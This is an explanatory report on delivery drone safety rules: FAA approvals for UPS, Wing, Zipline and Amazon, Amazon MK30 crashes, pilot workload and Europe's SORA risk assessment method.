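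The pilot can tell the drone to hold, reverse course, resume or make an emergency landing, but nobody can steer it sideways. Under the EU's legal definition this would still be automatic flight, since the pilot can intervene. Having only four commands makes mistakes less likely and leaves the pilot less to do, but it also means the drone can't move sideways to avoid an approaching aeroplane. Usually that shouldn't matter. UPS's drones fly at about 275 feet, so an aeroplane at 500 feet passes 225 feet above them, and descending 25 feet is enough to restore the 250-foot clearance. An aircraft at 275 feet is much harder to avoid, because the drone would have to descend almost to the ground or get 2,000 feet away along its route.

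In 2023 UPS asked to move its pilots to a control room in Kentucky, from which they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. A route that used a pilot and two observers on site would at first need a remote pilot and three observers. UPS could save labour only by removing the observers, and it proposed replacing them with a ground radar made by Raytheon that shows each aircraft on the pilot's screen. An aircraft's symbol turns yellow, with a spoken "caution, caution", when the aircraft enters the alert zone. It turns red when the aircraft is on course to come too close, and the pilot must then act. Ground staff would still inspect the drones.

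UPS reported that the radar did at least as well as an observer, though the company was still compiling the data from its last test phase when it applied. The FAA granted the petition in September 2023. The radar replaced the observers, but each pilot would still fly only one drone at first.

### Wing, Zipline and Amazon

| | Wing | Zipline | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14 lb or 24 lb loaded, depending on model | P1 under 55 lb loaded; P2 55 lb empty | MK30 83 lb loaded |
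| Heaviest parcel | 2.7 lb or 6.6 lb | P1 about 4 lb; P2 8 lb | 5 lb |
| Finding other aircraft | ADS-B | P1: ADS-B and microphones | Cameras and other onboard sensors |
| Delivery | Lowers the parcel on a tether | P1 drops it by parachute; P2 lowers it from 300 ft | Drops it from 13 ft |
| Protection if the flight fails | Light airframe | Parachute for the whole drone | Backup systems and a landing spot the drone finds itself |

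Wing uses ADS-B to check the airspace for conflicts before a flight and to watch for threats during it, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*. Wing describes the in-flight avoidance as an extra layer on top of the planning. Using ADS-B suits Dallas, where most aircraft have to broadcast it.

Zipline's P1 first carried blood to clinics in Rwanda and Ghana. It is a small fixed-wing aeroplane that a launcher throws into the air and a wire catches on its return. AVweb's *FAA Grants Zipline Authorization For BVLOS Drone Deliveries* reports that it uses microphones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Its emergency parachute, described in the FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), suits a drone that can't hover. Zipline executives told the investment firm Sequoia Capital, in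 *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, that the drone has two flight computers, and that switching from one to the other had recently saved a delivery in mid-flight.

Amazon relies most on the drone's own perception. The company says the MK30's cameras feed only the drone's software and that no person monitors a live picture. When the MK30 meets bad weather, an obstacle or several failures at once, it makes what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, switching from forward flight to hovering and scanning for a clear place to come down. UPS's planners choose the M2's emergency landing spots in advance, whereas the MK30 has to find its own. Its method works anywhere but depends on the cameras recognising hazards such as a wire or a garden chair.

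DroneXL has found no mention of a parachute in any filing or specification for the MK30, and Amazon didn't answer the site's questions about it. Ignoring drag, a fully loaded MK30 falling from 200 feet would hit the ground with about 22,600 joules, and Wing's 14-pound model with about 3,800. Both are far above the 80 joules on which the 250-gram limit is based, so safety depends mostly on keeping either drone from falling.

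The FAA accepted all three designs, which is some evidence that the air-carrier route did not push companies towards one solution. Police forces chose among ready-made packages, and most took the cheapest. Each delivery company instead argued for its own aircraft, an option open only to companies that could afford to make such a case.

### How many drones per pilot

The operating specifications attached to an air carrier's certificate set how many drones each pilot may supervise, so a company needs FAA approval to raise the number. In December 2021 the FAA let Wing raise its limit in Christiansburg, Virginia, from two drones per pilot to eight, according to the agency's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*. Eight was the maximum for busy periods. Wing expected about 100 flights a day, and if each took ten minutes and the site was open for ten hours, fewer than two drones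 would be in the air on average. The document is an environmental review, which covers noise and eagle nests but not pilots' workload.

By late 2022 Wing's pilots were supervising several flights at once from a control room in the Dallas area, including flights in Virginia. The Verge Today's *Wing alphabet remote drone command centers* (2022) describes them watching the drones on maps, with live video from the launch sites shown above the maps. Amazon's manager in Baton Rouge told a local club in September 2026 that the site holds 20 drones and can fly ten at once, but did not give the number of pilots. UPS's M2 drones had one pilot each in 2023.

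Researchers often start with a simple estimate called fan-out. If each drone needs attention for I minutes and can then fly unattended for N minutes, one person can supervise N/I + 1 drones in turn. For example, if each drone needs half a minute of attention after every nine and a half minutes unattended, one person can supervise 20. This assumes that the person never rests and that no two drones need attention at the same time.

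In a 2007 experiment, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. At 16 missiles, participants' performance on three measures and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. The results suggested that people start to do worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the example would cut 20 drones to 14.

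Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University later studied a much larger group, with one commander supervising a swarm of 100 ground and aerial robots in a military field exercise. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions still succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from a single highly trained team, and losing a few robots is acceptable in a military exercise but not in deliveries over a suburb. On the other hand, redirecting missiles is probably harder than watching delivery drones that mostly need no help, so neither study gives a number that the FAA could simply adopt.

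Delay matters more than average workload. Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of help once an hour at random. With eight drones, about 6% of requests will arrive while the pilot is already helping another drone. With 30 drones, about 21% will. An aeroplane at 120 knots covers one nautical mile in 30 seconds, so if the pilot must spend that long on one drone before moving another out of the way, the second drone needs to detect the aeroplane one nautical mile farther away. The detection distance in the earlier worked example would increase from 1.4 to 2.4 nautical miles. Companies that want one pilot to supervise many drones therefore have a strong reason to make the drones avoid aircraft by themselves, which companies that must have one pilot per drone lack.

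The calculation also assumes that drones get into trouble independently. A thunderstorm or a bad software update can affect all of them at once, leaving the pilot with eight or even thirty simultaneous emergencies. On two occasions, Amazon had two drone accidents close together.

### Sharing the sky over North Texas

The pilot's workload would also grow if someone had to keep rival companies' drones apart by hand. On 30 July 2024 the FAA (2024) announced that it had authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace around Dallas without always keeping the drones in sight, using software to coordinate their flights. The companies had begun testing the software in 2023, first in simulation and then in thousands of live flights, according to 50SkyShades.

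The coordination follows an ASTM standard, and it happens before take-off:

1. The company's software describes the flight as a chain of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. It checks a shared directory for other companies' flights that touch those blocks, and asks those companies' systems directly for the details.
3. If a block overlaps with a flight that another company has already registered, the software changes the route or delays the departure.
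4. It registers the flight. The directory refuses the registration unless the company has the latest version of every overlapping plan, so two companies can't claim the same block at the same moment.
5. During the flight the company checks that the drone stays in its blocks, and it warns the others if the drone leaves them.

For example, if a Zipline drone has booked a crossing above a shopping centre from 12:04:00 to 12:04:40, a Wing drone that would arrive at 12:04:20 can leave half a minute later. No pilot has to phone anyone, and Wing doesn't need any information about Zipline's customers beyond the booked blocks of airspace.

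The blocks of airspace have to be large enough to allow for wind and navigation errors, so a drone that holds its position and timing well needs less space, which gives designers a reason to improve both. In May 2025 Wing and Flytrex, another delivery company, announced that they were using the standard in daily flights (*Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*, Business Wire, 2025). Flytrex has since added real-time deconfliction (DroneLife, 2026). The service does not help drones avoid helicopters or cranes.

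### Two drones that thought they had landed

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. It was flying back to land when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Both fell, and nobody was hurt. An MK30 without its package gains about 23,000 joules of kinetic energy in a fall from 217 feet, ignoring drag.

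The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", a finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, explains that the drones measured their height with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light, and that the update made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. Those readings led the software to register the drones as being on the ground.

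The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in on landing. It registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a faulty lidar alone couldn't have shut off the motors. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Bloomberg's sources thought the prongs might have prevented the crashes, but Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to do the same job. The delivery method may also explain the change, since the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens and the MK30 drops parcels from the air. There is no sign that any rule led Amazon to remove the prongs, and saving weight and cost is a more likely reason.

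Accounts of the weather differ. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. If that is right, the fault was easier to trigger than Bloomberg's account suggests. Both accounts give the software update as the cause. Amazon paused customer deliveries in January 2025, citing dust in Arizona, and the FAA approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March.

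In a February 2025 test, Amazon deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Testing aircraft avoidance and obstacle avoidance separately isn't enough, because a drone that can do each alone may still fail when it has to do both at once.

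### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones on commercial flights near Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane. NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes the National Transportation Safety Board's records, gives the timeline. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles from rooftops twice a day. That morning they finished at about 06:58 and found none. The crane was already on site but folded, and its crew raised it between 07:30 and 08:00. The next scan was due around midday.

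At 09:49 the first drone, flying its planned route at about 200 feet, hit the crane's boom. According to the NTSB text in Adam Report (2025), the second drone took off at 09:56, seven minutes after the first stopped recording data, and hit the crane while the crane operator was looking at where the first had struck. Batteries burned on the ground, but nobody was hurt.

The twice-daily scan relied on people and couldn't keep up with changes at a building site. The onboard sensors should have been the backup, and investigators haven't explained why the sensors didn't keep either drone clear. AOPA, which opposes parts of the FAA's 2025 proposal, said that two drones hitting the same obstacle showed a "systemic problem". That seems fair, despite AOPA's interest in the rule.

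A rule in the launch software that stops departures along a route when a drone on it disappears would have kept the second MK30 on the ground, without a better sensor. A pilot watching a map could also have stopped the launch if the map showed drones that had stopped reporting. The FAA now lets most of Amazon's sites make 1,000 flights a day between 6 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., or about one a minute. At that rate, about seven drones would have left in those seven minutes.

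Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon stopped flights in Arizona the next day and planned to resume them the day after. Amazon said it had completed its own review and would look more carefully for moving obstructions such as cranes, so the first remedy was more human inspection.

Thin cables have since been involved in two incidents. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 cut into a customer's internet line while climbing away from a garden, then landed safely. On 20 November 2026, a customer near Detroit said another had struck a fibre-optic line while climbing, lost a propeller and ended up on a neighbour's garage roof. In February 2026, one hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and came down on the pavement with its propellers turning. Britain is investigating a crash in Darlington, according to Shopifreaks'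 *Amazon plans to expand Prime Air drone delivery* (2026).

Zipline has had failures too. The P2 released its parachute twice over Texas in six weeks, according to DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026), and DroneDJ describes a test of new flight-control software that went wrong in March 2025. DroneXL counts a parachute release as an incident even if the drone comes down gently, so its tally can make a cautious design look worse than one that keeps flying.

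### How often they crash

These accidents are hard to turn into a rate. By 19 August 2026, four MK30s had hit something on commercial flights in the US. That day Amazon gave a total of more than 70,000 flights, though DroneXL warned that the period and type of flight were unstated. That would be about one collision per 17,500 flights. But 70,000 can't be the full count, because Amazon also said it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 alone, and an MK30 carries one at a time. Only one of the four collisions happened in 2026, and one collision in at least 200,000 deliveries is a rate less than a tenth as high. One event is too few to estimate a rate well, and nobody outside Amazon can tell which total to use.

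Wing's record looks better. DroneXL lists one American incident involving Wing, which has made over a million deliveries worldwide. Walmart, which uses both Wing and Zipline, reported more than 400,000 drone deliveries in the 89 days to 30 April 2026. At a rate of one collision per 17,500 flights, there would have been more than 20 collisions in that time.

Zipline has the longest record, with more than 125 million miles and no serious injuries by its own count. DroneLife compares this with American driving, where 120 million miles result in about 100 injuries and at least one death. The difference in injuries is large enough to be meaningful, though many road injuries are minor. The absence of deaths is much weaker evidence because, by the same arithmetic as for flight testing, 125 million miles without a death only rule out a rate above one per 42 million miles, so the death rate could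 still be higher than for driving. Much of that distance was also flown on medical routes to remote clinics in Africa, where a falling drone is less likely to hit anyone than in a Dallas suburb.

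## European risk assessments and the designs they reward, 2012 to 2026

France legalised commercial drone flights on 11 April 2012, when American companies still had no ordinary legal way to make them. The French order allowed some flights out of the pilot's sight. According to the law firm Lexing (2014), it divided drones into seven categories, mainly by weight and propulsion, and limited commercial work to four scenarios. These depended on the drone's range and height, whether the pilot could see it, and above all what it flew over.

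Scenarios S-1 and S-3 required the pilot to keep the drone in sight. S-2 allowed flights out of sight up to 1 km away, over ground with nobody on it. S-4 allowed longer flights out of sight, but only away from towns and with a drone of up to 2 kg. A company that wanted to survey a long railway therefore needed a very light aircraft. The Toulouse manufacturer Delair sold a fixed-wing drone, the DT18, that weighed about 2 kg.

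The DGAC, the French civil aviation authority, also required an engine cut-off for S-2 flights and clarified the requirement in its August 2017 guide. Cutting the engines destroys the drone, but over empty ground that is safer than letting it fly on out of sight.

The French government later said the 2012 rules had helped create a drone industry and jobs, in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. It was praising its own rules, and part of that growth would probably have happened anyway because cheap camera drones reached the market at about the same time. The rules' effect on individual designs is easier to believe, because the order specified a weight and manufacturers built to it.

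### The three European categories

The European Commission's 2019 drone regulation replaced national systems like France's with three categories. The open category covers low-risk flights within sight, using drones with the class labels C0 to C4. The certified category covers carrying people, carrying dangerous goods that could badly harm bystanders, and other flights whose risk is closer to that of crewed aviation. Most flights that commercial operators want to make beyond the pilot's sight fall in the specific category, between these two.

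An operator in the specific category can declare that a flight fits a standard scenario, apply for an authorisation backed by a risk assessment, or hold a certificate that lets it approve its own flights. The risk assessment has to consider the drone's design. *Article 11 Rules for conducting an operational risk assessment*, the British copy of the relevant clause, lists means of avoiding collisions, systems that limit the energy of an impact, and frangibility (how readily the drone breaks up).

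The usual method of assessing risk is SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators, writes it, and EASA adapts it for the EU. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced version 2.5 in September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force alongside it.

Europe's Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) starts from numerical safety targets, which the FAA's waiver process lacks. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The targets for collisions with crewed aircraft are fewer than one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly look out for each other, and fewer than one per billion hours where controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA regards these as levels of risk that society already accepts from crewed aviation.

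The operator first describes the flight, then scores the risk to people below and the risk to other aircraft. The two scores set an assurance level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which determines how much evidence the operator needs. EASA advises operators to agree the scores with their national authority before collecting that evidence. American waiver applicants, by contrast, complained to GAO that they had to learn what the FAA wanted by trial and error.

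### Ground risk

The ground score depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people beneath it. These are the scores for smaller drones:

| People per square km | Up to 1 m across and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 (suburb) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
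| Under 50,000 (city) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 (crowds) | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Each extra point stands for roughly ten times the risk. Every population band is ten times denser than the one before it. Every size column also assumes that a crash endangers ten times the area: 6.5 square metres for the smallest drones, 65 for the next size and 650 for the one after. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is

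λ × ρ × A

where λ is how often the operator loses control, ρ the number of people per square metre and A the area that a crash endangers. SORA assumes that nearly everyone within that area dies.

For speed, SORA uses the highest airspeed a pilot can command, as defined by the designer. Flying slowly on a particular day does not lower the risk score, but limiting a small drone to 25 metres per second in software can lower it by a point. Thresholds like this caused trouble in the weight rules, which treated a 251-gram drone and an 800-gram drone alike. SORA makes its thresholds less rigid by letting operators calculate the endangered area for their own drones, and EASA provides an online tool for this.

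The operator can then subtract points for measures that reduce the risk. Flying where most people are indoors subtracts one or two points, provided the drone wouldn't go through a roof. Restricting the place or time of the flight so that fewer people are underneath also subtracts one or two. Watching the ground and steering away from people subtracts one. A parachute, a frame that breaks apart on impact or another feature that makes a crash less deadly subtracts one point if it reduces the risk by about 90%, and two if it reduces it by about 99%.

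A parachute that reduces the risk by 80% therefore earns nothing, at least by the table.

### Air risk

For air risk, SORA puts airspace into four classes, from ARC-a, where a drone will almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, where it often will. The class depends on height, nearby airports, whether controllers manage the airspace, and whether the land below is urban or rural. Flights very close to obstacles can count as ARC-a, an approach much like shielded flight in the United States. Flights over parts of northern Sweden can too, because there is hardly any air traffic there.

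A drone flying beyond line of sight must then avoid other aircraft well enough for its class. The requirements come from JARUS (2019), and EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) gives the European version. The requirements use the risk ratio, as the American standards do.

| Air risk class | Highest risk ratio | What the guidance expects |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | None set | No particular avoidance system |
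| ARC-b | 0.66 | Detect about 50% of aircraft, and be able to descend to 60 feet within a minute |
| ARC-c | 0.33 | Detect about 90% of aircraft, and show that the avoidance manoeuvres work |
| ARC-d | 0.1 | A system built to a recognised industry standard |

The limit in ARC-b is a ratio of 0.66. A drone that detects half of all aircraft and avoids them all would have a ratio of 0.5, so it could fail to avoid almost a third of the aircraft it detects and still meet the limit. In ARC-c, a drone that detects 90% has to avoid about three quarters of the aircraft it detects. The American F3442 standard is stricter than ARC-b, with a limit of 0.30 for aircraft that don't broadcast. SORA can accept a weaker system in quiet airspace because it first accounts for how few encounters happen there.

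The 50% is a share of all the aircraft a drone is likely to meet, including those that don't broadcast, so a receiver alone is enough only where at least half of the traffic carries a compatible transmitter. Many European gliders use FLARM, a collision-warning radio that an ADS-B receiver doesn't necessarily pick up, and EASA's guidance suggests a FLARM receiver for areas with many gliders.

In the guidance's example for ARC-b, a pilot reacts when an aircraft comes within 3 nautical miles. An aeroplane at 120 knots covers that distance in 90 seconds. If the pilot receives its position every 5 seconds with a 10-second delay, the command takes 5 seconds to reach the drone, and the descent takes a minute, the pilot has 10 seconds left to decide, which is workable for one pilot with one drone. A multirotor can easily descend from 120 metres to 60 feet in a minute, as this requires less than 2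 metres per second.

A human observer does not have to meet these ratios. EASA accepts flight within line of sight, or with observers posted along the route, as adequate avoidance in every air risk class. Observers can also reduce the initial class by one step, though not to ARC-a. EASA assumes an observer can't see aircraft more than 2 nautical miles away, but it doesn't require the operator to show how many aircraft the observer notices. The FAA made the same exception for people, so European and American companies with unproven sensors have the same reason to hire observers instead.

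### A drone over a suburb, with and without a parachute

A drone up to 3 metres across that can fly at 35 metres per second scores 6 over a suburb. Suppose that the airspace is ARC-b and that the operator claims no credit for people being indoors. The assurance level comes from this table, which has the final ground scores along the top:

| Air risk class | 2 or less | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
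| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

With a score of 6, the flight is at level V. A parachute that reduces the risk by 90% lowers the score to 5 and the level to IV. A parachute that reduces the risk by 99%, with EASA's confirmation, lowers the score to 4 and the level to III.

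| | No parachute | 90% reduction | 99% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground score | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Assurance level | V | IV | III |
| Acceptable rate of losing control | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Who vouches for the drone's design | EASA, with a type certificate | EASA, with a design verification report | The designer, with a statement |
| Who vouches for the parachute | Not applicable | EASA, within the same report | EASA, with a report on the parachute |
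| Safety objectives at the strictest standard, out of 17 | 15 | 4 | 1 |

The 17 safety objectives include maintenance, crew training, the radio link and the reliability of the design. At level V the operator needs a drone with a type certificate, like the one Matternet got from the FAA for its M2. At level III the national authority can accept the designer's own statement. The operator still needs EASA to review the parachute, but reviewing one component should be much less work than reviewing a whole aircraft.

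The level III drone is allowed to lose control a hundred times as often as the level V drone because each of its crashes is a hundredth as dangerous, so the expected harm to people on the ground is the same.

In the densest suburb the band allows, with 5,000 people per square kilometre, an area of 65 square metres contains a third of a person on average. If everybody were outdoors, a drone without a parachute that lost control once per 100,000 hours would cause about 3.3 deaths per million hours, more than three times the target. At 1,500 people per square kilometre, it would cause almost exactly one. Adding a parachute makes each crash 100 times less dangerous, but the relaxed reliability requirement multiplies the number of crashes by 100, so the death rate doesn't change.

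Uncontrolled airspace over a town normally starts in ARC-c, so the operator in the example would first have to justify a lower class, perhaps by showing that few aircraft fly there. Without that justification, the best parachute would reduce the level only from V to IV, and EASA would have to verify the whole design. In the lower class, if the drone were also too light to go through a roof, the operator could subtract another point for shelter and reach level II. The parachute lowers the level most in quiet airspace and not at all in ARC-d, where every flight is at level VI.

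### How good the parachute has to be

One way to reach 99% is to cut both the area a crash endangers and the chance that it kills a person it hits by 90%. A drone that descends steeply under a parachute endangers a smaller area than one that hits the ground at speed and slides. If that area falls from 65 to 6.5 square metres and the impact kills only one in ten of the people it hits, the total reduction is 99%. EASA's guidance, drawing on car-crash research, equates a one-in-ten chance of death with a 30% chance of serious injury.

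EASA's guidance requires that no single failure both cause the loss of control and make the parachute less effective. That favours giving the parachute its own sensors and battery. Matternet's M2, for example, has a separate parachute battery. To earn the full two points, the parachute must also open automatically wherever a pilot would otherwise have to trigger it.

The operator must keep a buffer around the flight area, by default as wide as the drone's maximum height, but wind can carry a drone under a parachute farther than that. A drone that descends from 120 metres at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to land, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 240 metres sideways in that time, twice the default buffer. The ground score depends on the most crowded part of the whole area, buffer included, so a buffer that reaches a denser neighbourhood can cancel some of the parachute's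 benefit. Flying lower or opening the parachute later reduces the drift, but a parachute needs some height to work.

### Proof by flying

Up to level III, an operator can replace much of the engineering evidence with flight hours. Under the 3/T rule for failure-free flying, the minimum without losing control is 30 hours for level I, 300 for level II and 3,000 for level III. Level IV would take 30,000 hours, and EASA considers flight testing impractical from that level up.

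EASA also allows operators to earn higher levels through ordinary flights. An operator authorised at level II to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre can move up to level III, and areas with up to 5,000, after flying 3,000 hours without losing control. The other operating conditions must stay the same, and the denser area must not bring new hazards. This gives operators a reason to keep careful flight records. American waivers mostly gave them no such reason.

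SORA counts an unplanned parachute landing as a loss of control, even inside the approved area, so one such landing would spoil a 3,000-hour record. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often the drone fails, but it also gives a company close to its 3,000 hours a reason to make its parachute slower to open, which would put the people below at greater risk.

### Keeping a failed drone inside its area

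A drone can also fail by flying away, so SORA requires containment, meaning measures that stop a failing drone from leaving its approved area. The operator works out how far into the surrounding area a runaway drone might fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the suburban drone, this distance is 6.3 km.

At the lowest containment standard, no failure likely to happen in the drone's lifetime may take it out of its flight area. If the drone does leave, the operator must end the flight at once. The medium and high standards also require that no single failure take the drone beyond the buffer. EASA suggests an independent flight termination system, a second emergency flight controller, or a tether. EASA must verify compliance with the high standard.

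Less reliable drones need stronger containment. If 100,000 people gather for a concert within 1 km of the suburban flight, a drone without a parachute, at level V, needs only the lowest containment standard, while one with a parachute, at level III, needs the medium standard. This is because, under SORA, a level III drone is expected to lose control more often. A company that saves money on reliability by fitting a parachute may therefore need to buy a separate termination system.

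The Dutch regulator, ILT, found that version 2.0 required stronger containment for some flights than their risk justified. ILT wrote an alternative that changed when stronger containment was required but kept the technical requirements the same. EASA (2023) told operators that version 2.5 would be fully compatible with 2.0 except for containment, where it lowered the requirement.

### Automation in the specific category

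Unlike the open category, the specific category allows autonomous flight. EASA expects that high levels of automation may let operators fly without any means for a pilot to intervene. The rules on avoiding other aircraft allow a person to make each decision, a person to supervise the software, or the software to act without human involvement.

Several requirements favour automation in practice. From level III, the flight control system must stop a pilot's mistaken command from pushing the drone past its safe limits. In ARC-c, the pilot must be able to decide within 5 seconds of a warning, and the command must take effect within another 3. A pilot supervising many drones could easily miss that deadline, which is another reason to let a large fleet avoid aircraft automatically.

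Other requirements favour simple software for the most important functions. At the medium and high containment standards, any software whose errors could directly send the drone beyond its buffer must follow a recognised development standard. This is hard for a complicated navigation program, so an engineer can instead build a small, separate device that checks the drone's position and ends the flight if it crosses a boundary. Because the device catches the navigation program's mistakes, arguably only the device needs evidence that it meets the development standard.

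### Standard scenarios and classes C5 and C6

For common flights, the EU offers a quicker route that requires no risk assessment from the operator, who instead declares that they will follow a standard scenario and uses a drone with the matching class label. STS-01 covers flights within the pilot's sight over a controlled area in a town. STS-02 covers flights out of sight over a controlled area in a thinly populated region, up to 1 km from the pilot, or 2 km with observers.

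The C5 and C6 labels made equipment favored under SORA a requirement of product law. A class C5 drone, for STS-01, needs a low-speed mode, a way to end the flight that doesn't depend on its automatic flight controls, and something to soften the impact, such as a parachute. Manufacturers can sell a kit that turns a C3 drone into a C5. A class C6 drone, for STS-02, needs a programmable cage, a set of horizontal and vertical limits that the drone won't cross. Its termination system must be independent of both the cage and the flight controls.

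STS-02 resembles France's old S-2 scenario, with its 1 km range, empty ground and engine cut-off. But the C6 label also requires the drone itself to keep to the area, which the French system required only of the operator. According to PreventionBTP (2023), a French workplace safety site, France kept its national scenarios S-1 to S-3 until 1 January 2026 and then moved to the European ones. French operators could start as soon as the DGAC acknowledged their declaration.

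France did not keep its long-range S-4 scenario, and STS-02 does not cover such flights. The operator of a 2 kg survey drone that flies tens of kilometres now needs an authorisation. In this one respect, the common European rules are more restrictive than the French rules of 2012.

### The British version

Britain kept the EU regulation's text when it left the EU, then amended it separately. British operators used to write a safety case in a format set by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Mortimer (2025), in *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*, reported that a British version of SORA would take effect on 23 April 2025. Britain therefore moved to a version 2.5 method about five months before the EU did. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* uses JARUS's safety targets, and the CAA is working with JARUS on updated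 accident data.

In Britain, the drone retailer heliguy has permission at level II, one of the lower levels, to fly a DJI drone from a dock, out of sight and with a remote pilot, for Network Rail, which runs most of the country's railways (heliguy, *SAIL levels explained*). The drone is under a metre across, and on the European tables, which come from the same method, it would score 5 over a suburb and 4 over scattered houses. Level II requires a final score of 3 or less and quiet airspace, so on most routes the operator would need credit for shelter or for restricting where and when the drone flies.

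At level II, an operator doesn't have to prove to the authority that it meets six of the 17 objectives, including those on the designer's competence, the reliability of the design and the drone's fitness for bad weather. This lets heliguy use a mass-produced drone without persuading DJI to share its engineering files. The exemption greatly helps small, off-the-shelf drones and is sensible if they rarely fly over people, but it leaves little evidence that they are reliable.

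The Finnish regulator, Traficom, tells operators that staying over a railway or river in a populated area doesn't make a flight count as one over a thinly populated area. The operator can claim a lower density only at the next step of the risk assessment, where it has to justify the reduction. That seems right for a drone that might drift into the houses beside the track, but it means more work for an operator whose drone has effective containment.

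### Operators that approve themselves

A company with a light UAS operator certificate can approve some or all of its own flights in the specific category, depending on the terms of the certificate. It needs a safety management system and staff who can assess risks, and the national authority still supervises it. Manna, an Irish company that delivers takeaway food in the Dublin suburbs, has worked under such a certificate.

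The certificate suits a delivery company, which may want to open a new site every few weeks, because its own staff can assess each site instead of waiting for an official. To fly in another EU country, the company has to send the authority there its terms of approval and the locations, but it doesn't need to make a new application. At levels IV to VI, the certificate also counts as proof that the operator is a competent organisation.

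The certificate doesn't let a company approve its own drone's design, which still needs a verification report from EASA at level IV and a type certificate at level V. Self-approval is therefore most useful to companies that can stay at level III or below, and this gives them another reason to fit a good parachute.

Letting a company judge its own safety case is risky, particularly when a refusal would cost it money. Audits and the possibility of losing the certificate reduce the risk. An authority with few drone specialists may review an application no better than the company's own staff would. I expect self-approval to work well for firms with many similar flights and less well for firms with unusual ones.

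### U-space

Regulation 2021/664, the European law on drone traffic management, has applied since January 2023. It lets countries designate blocks of airspace as U-space, where drones must use a certified provider that shares their identities and positions, supplies maps of restricted areas, approves each flight plan and warns of nearby traffic. The voluntary coordination between delivery companies around Dallas covers only some of these services.

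A companion regulation requires crewed aircraft in U-space that aren't under air traffic control to continuously make themselves electronically visible to the service providers, using ADS-B Out or a cheaper low-power transmitter. This goes further than American law, which exempts many gliders and balloons. The traffic service should therefore alert a drone that uses it to nearly every aircraft nearby, so the drone's designer has much less reason to add a camera or radar. But if a transmitter fails or a pilot ignores the rule, a drone without those sensors has no other way to detect the aircraft.

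Below 150 metres, SORA lets an operator lower its air risk class by one step if a U-space structure and a mandatory separation service exist, the drone is electronically visible and has anti-collision lights, and the operator meets several other conditions. This credit has been slow to become useful. EASA's guidance on air risk still describes automated separation services as ones that "may not exist as such today". That wording dates from 2019, but the 2025 revision of SORA didn't change that part of the guidance.

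SORA doesn't yet cover collisions between two drones. EASA expects a company with many drones to have its own plan for keeping them apart, and leaves the rest to a future version.

### One method, many authorities

EASA checks designs for the whole EU, but national authorities issue the authorisations. Each authority chooses the population maps that set the ground score. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) points out that census maps often show shopping and industrial areas as empty, though they may be crowded during the day. An authority can correct this by assigning those areas a high density, then allow a larger reduction in the score if the operator shows that few people will be there at the time of the flight. Two authorities with different maps could therefore give the same flight different assurance levels.

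Timing also differs between authorities. According to CAA Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), Norwegian authorisations last two years, and the authority accepted new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026. An authority can review the evidence itself, take advice from an outside body, or let a qualified body issue the authorisation. This choice affects how long an operator waits, and a small authority that suddenly receives many applications has reason to use outside help.

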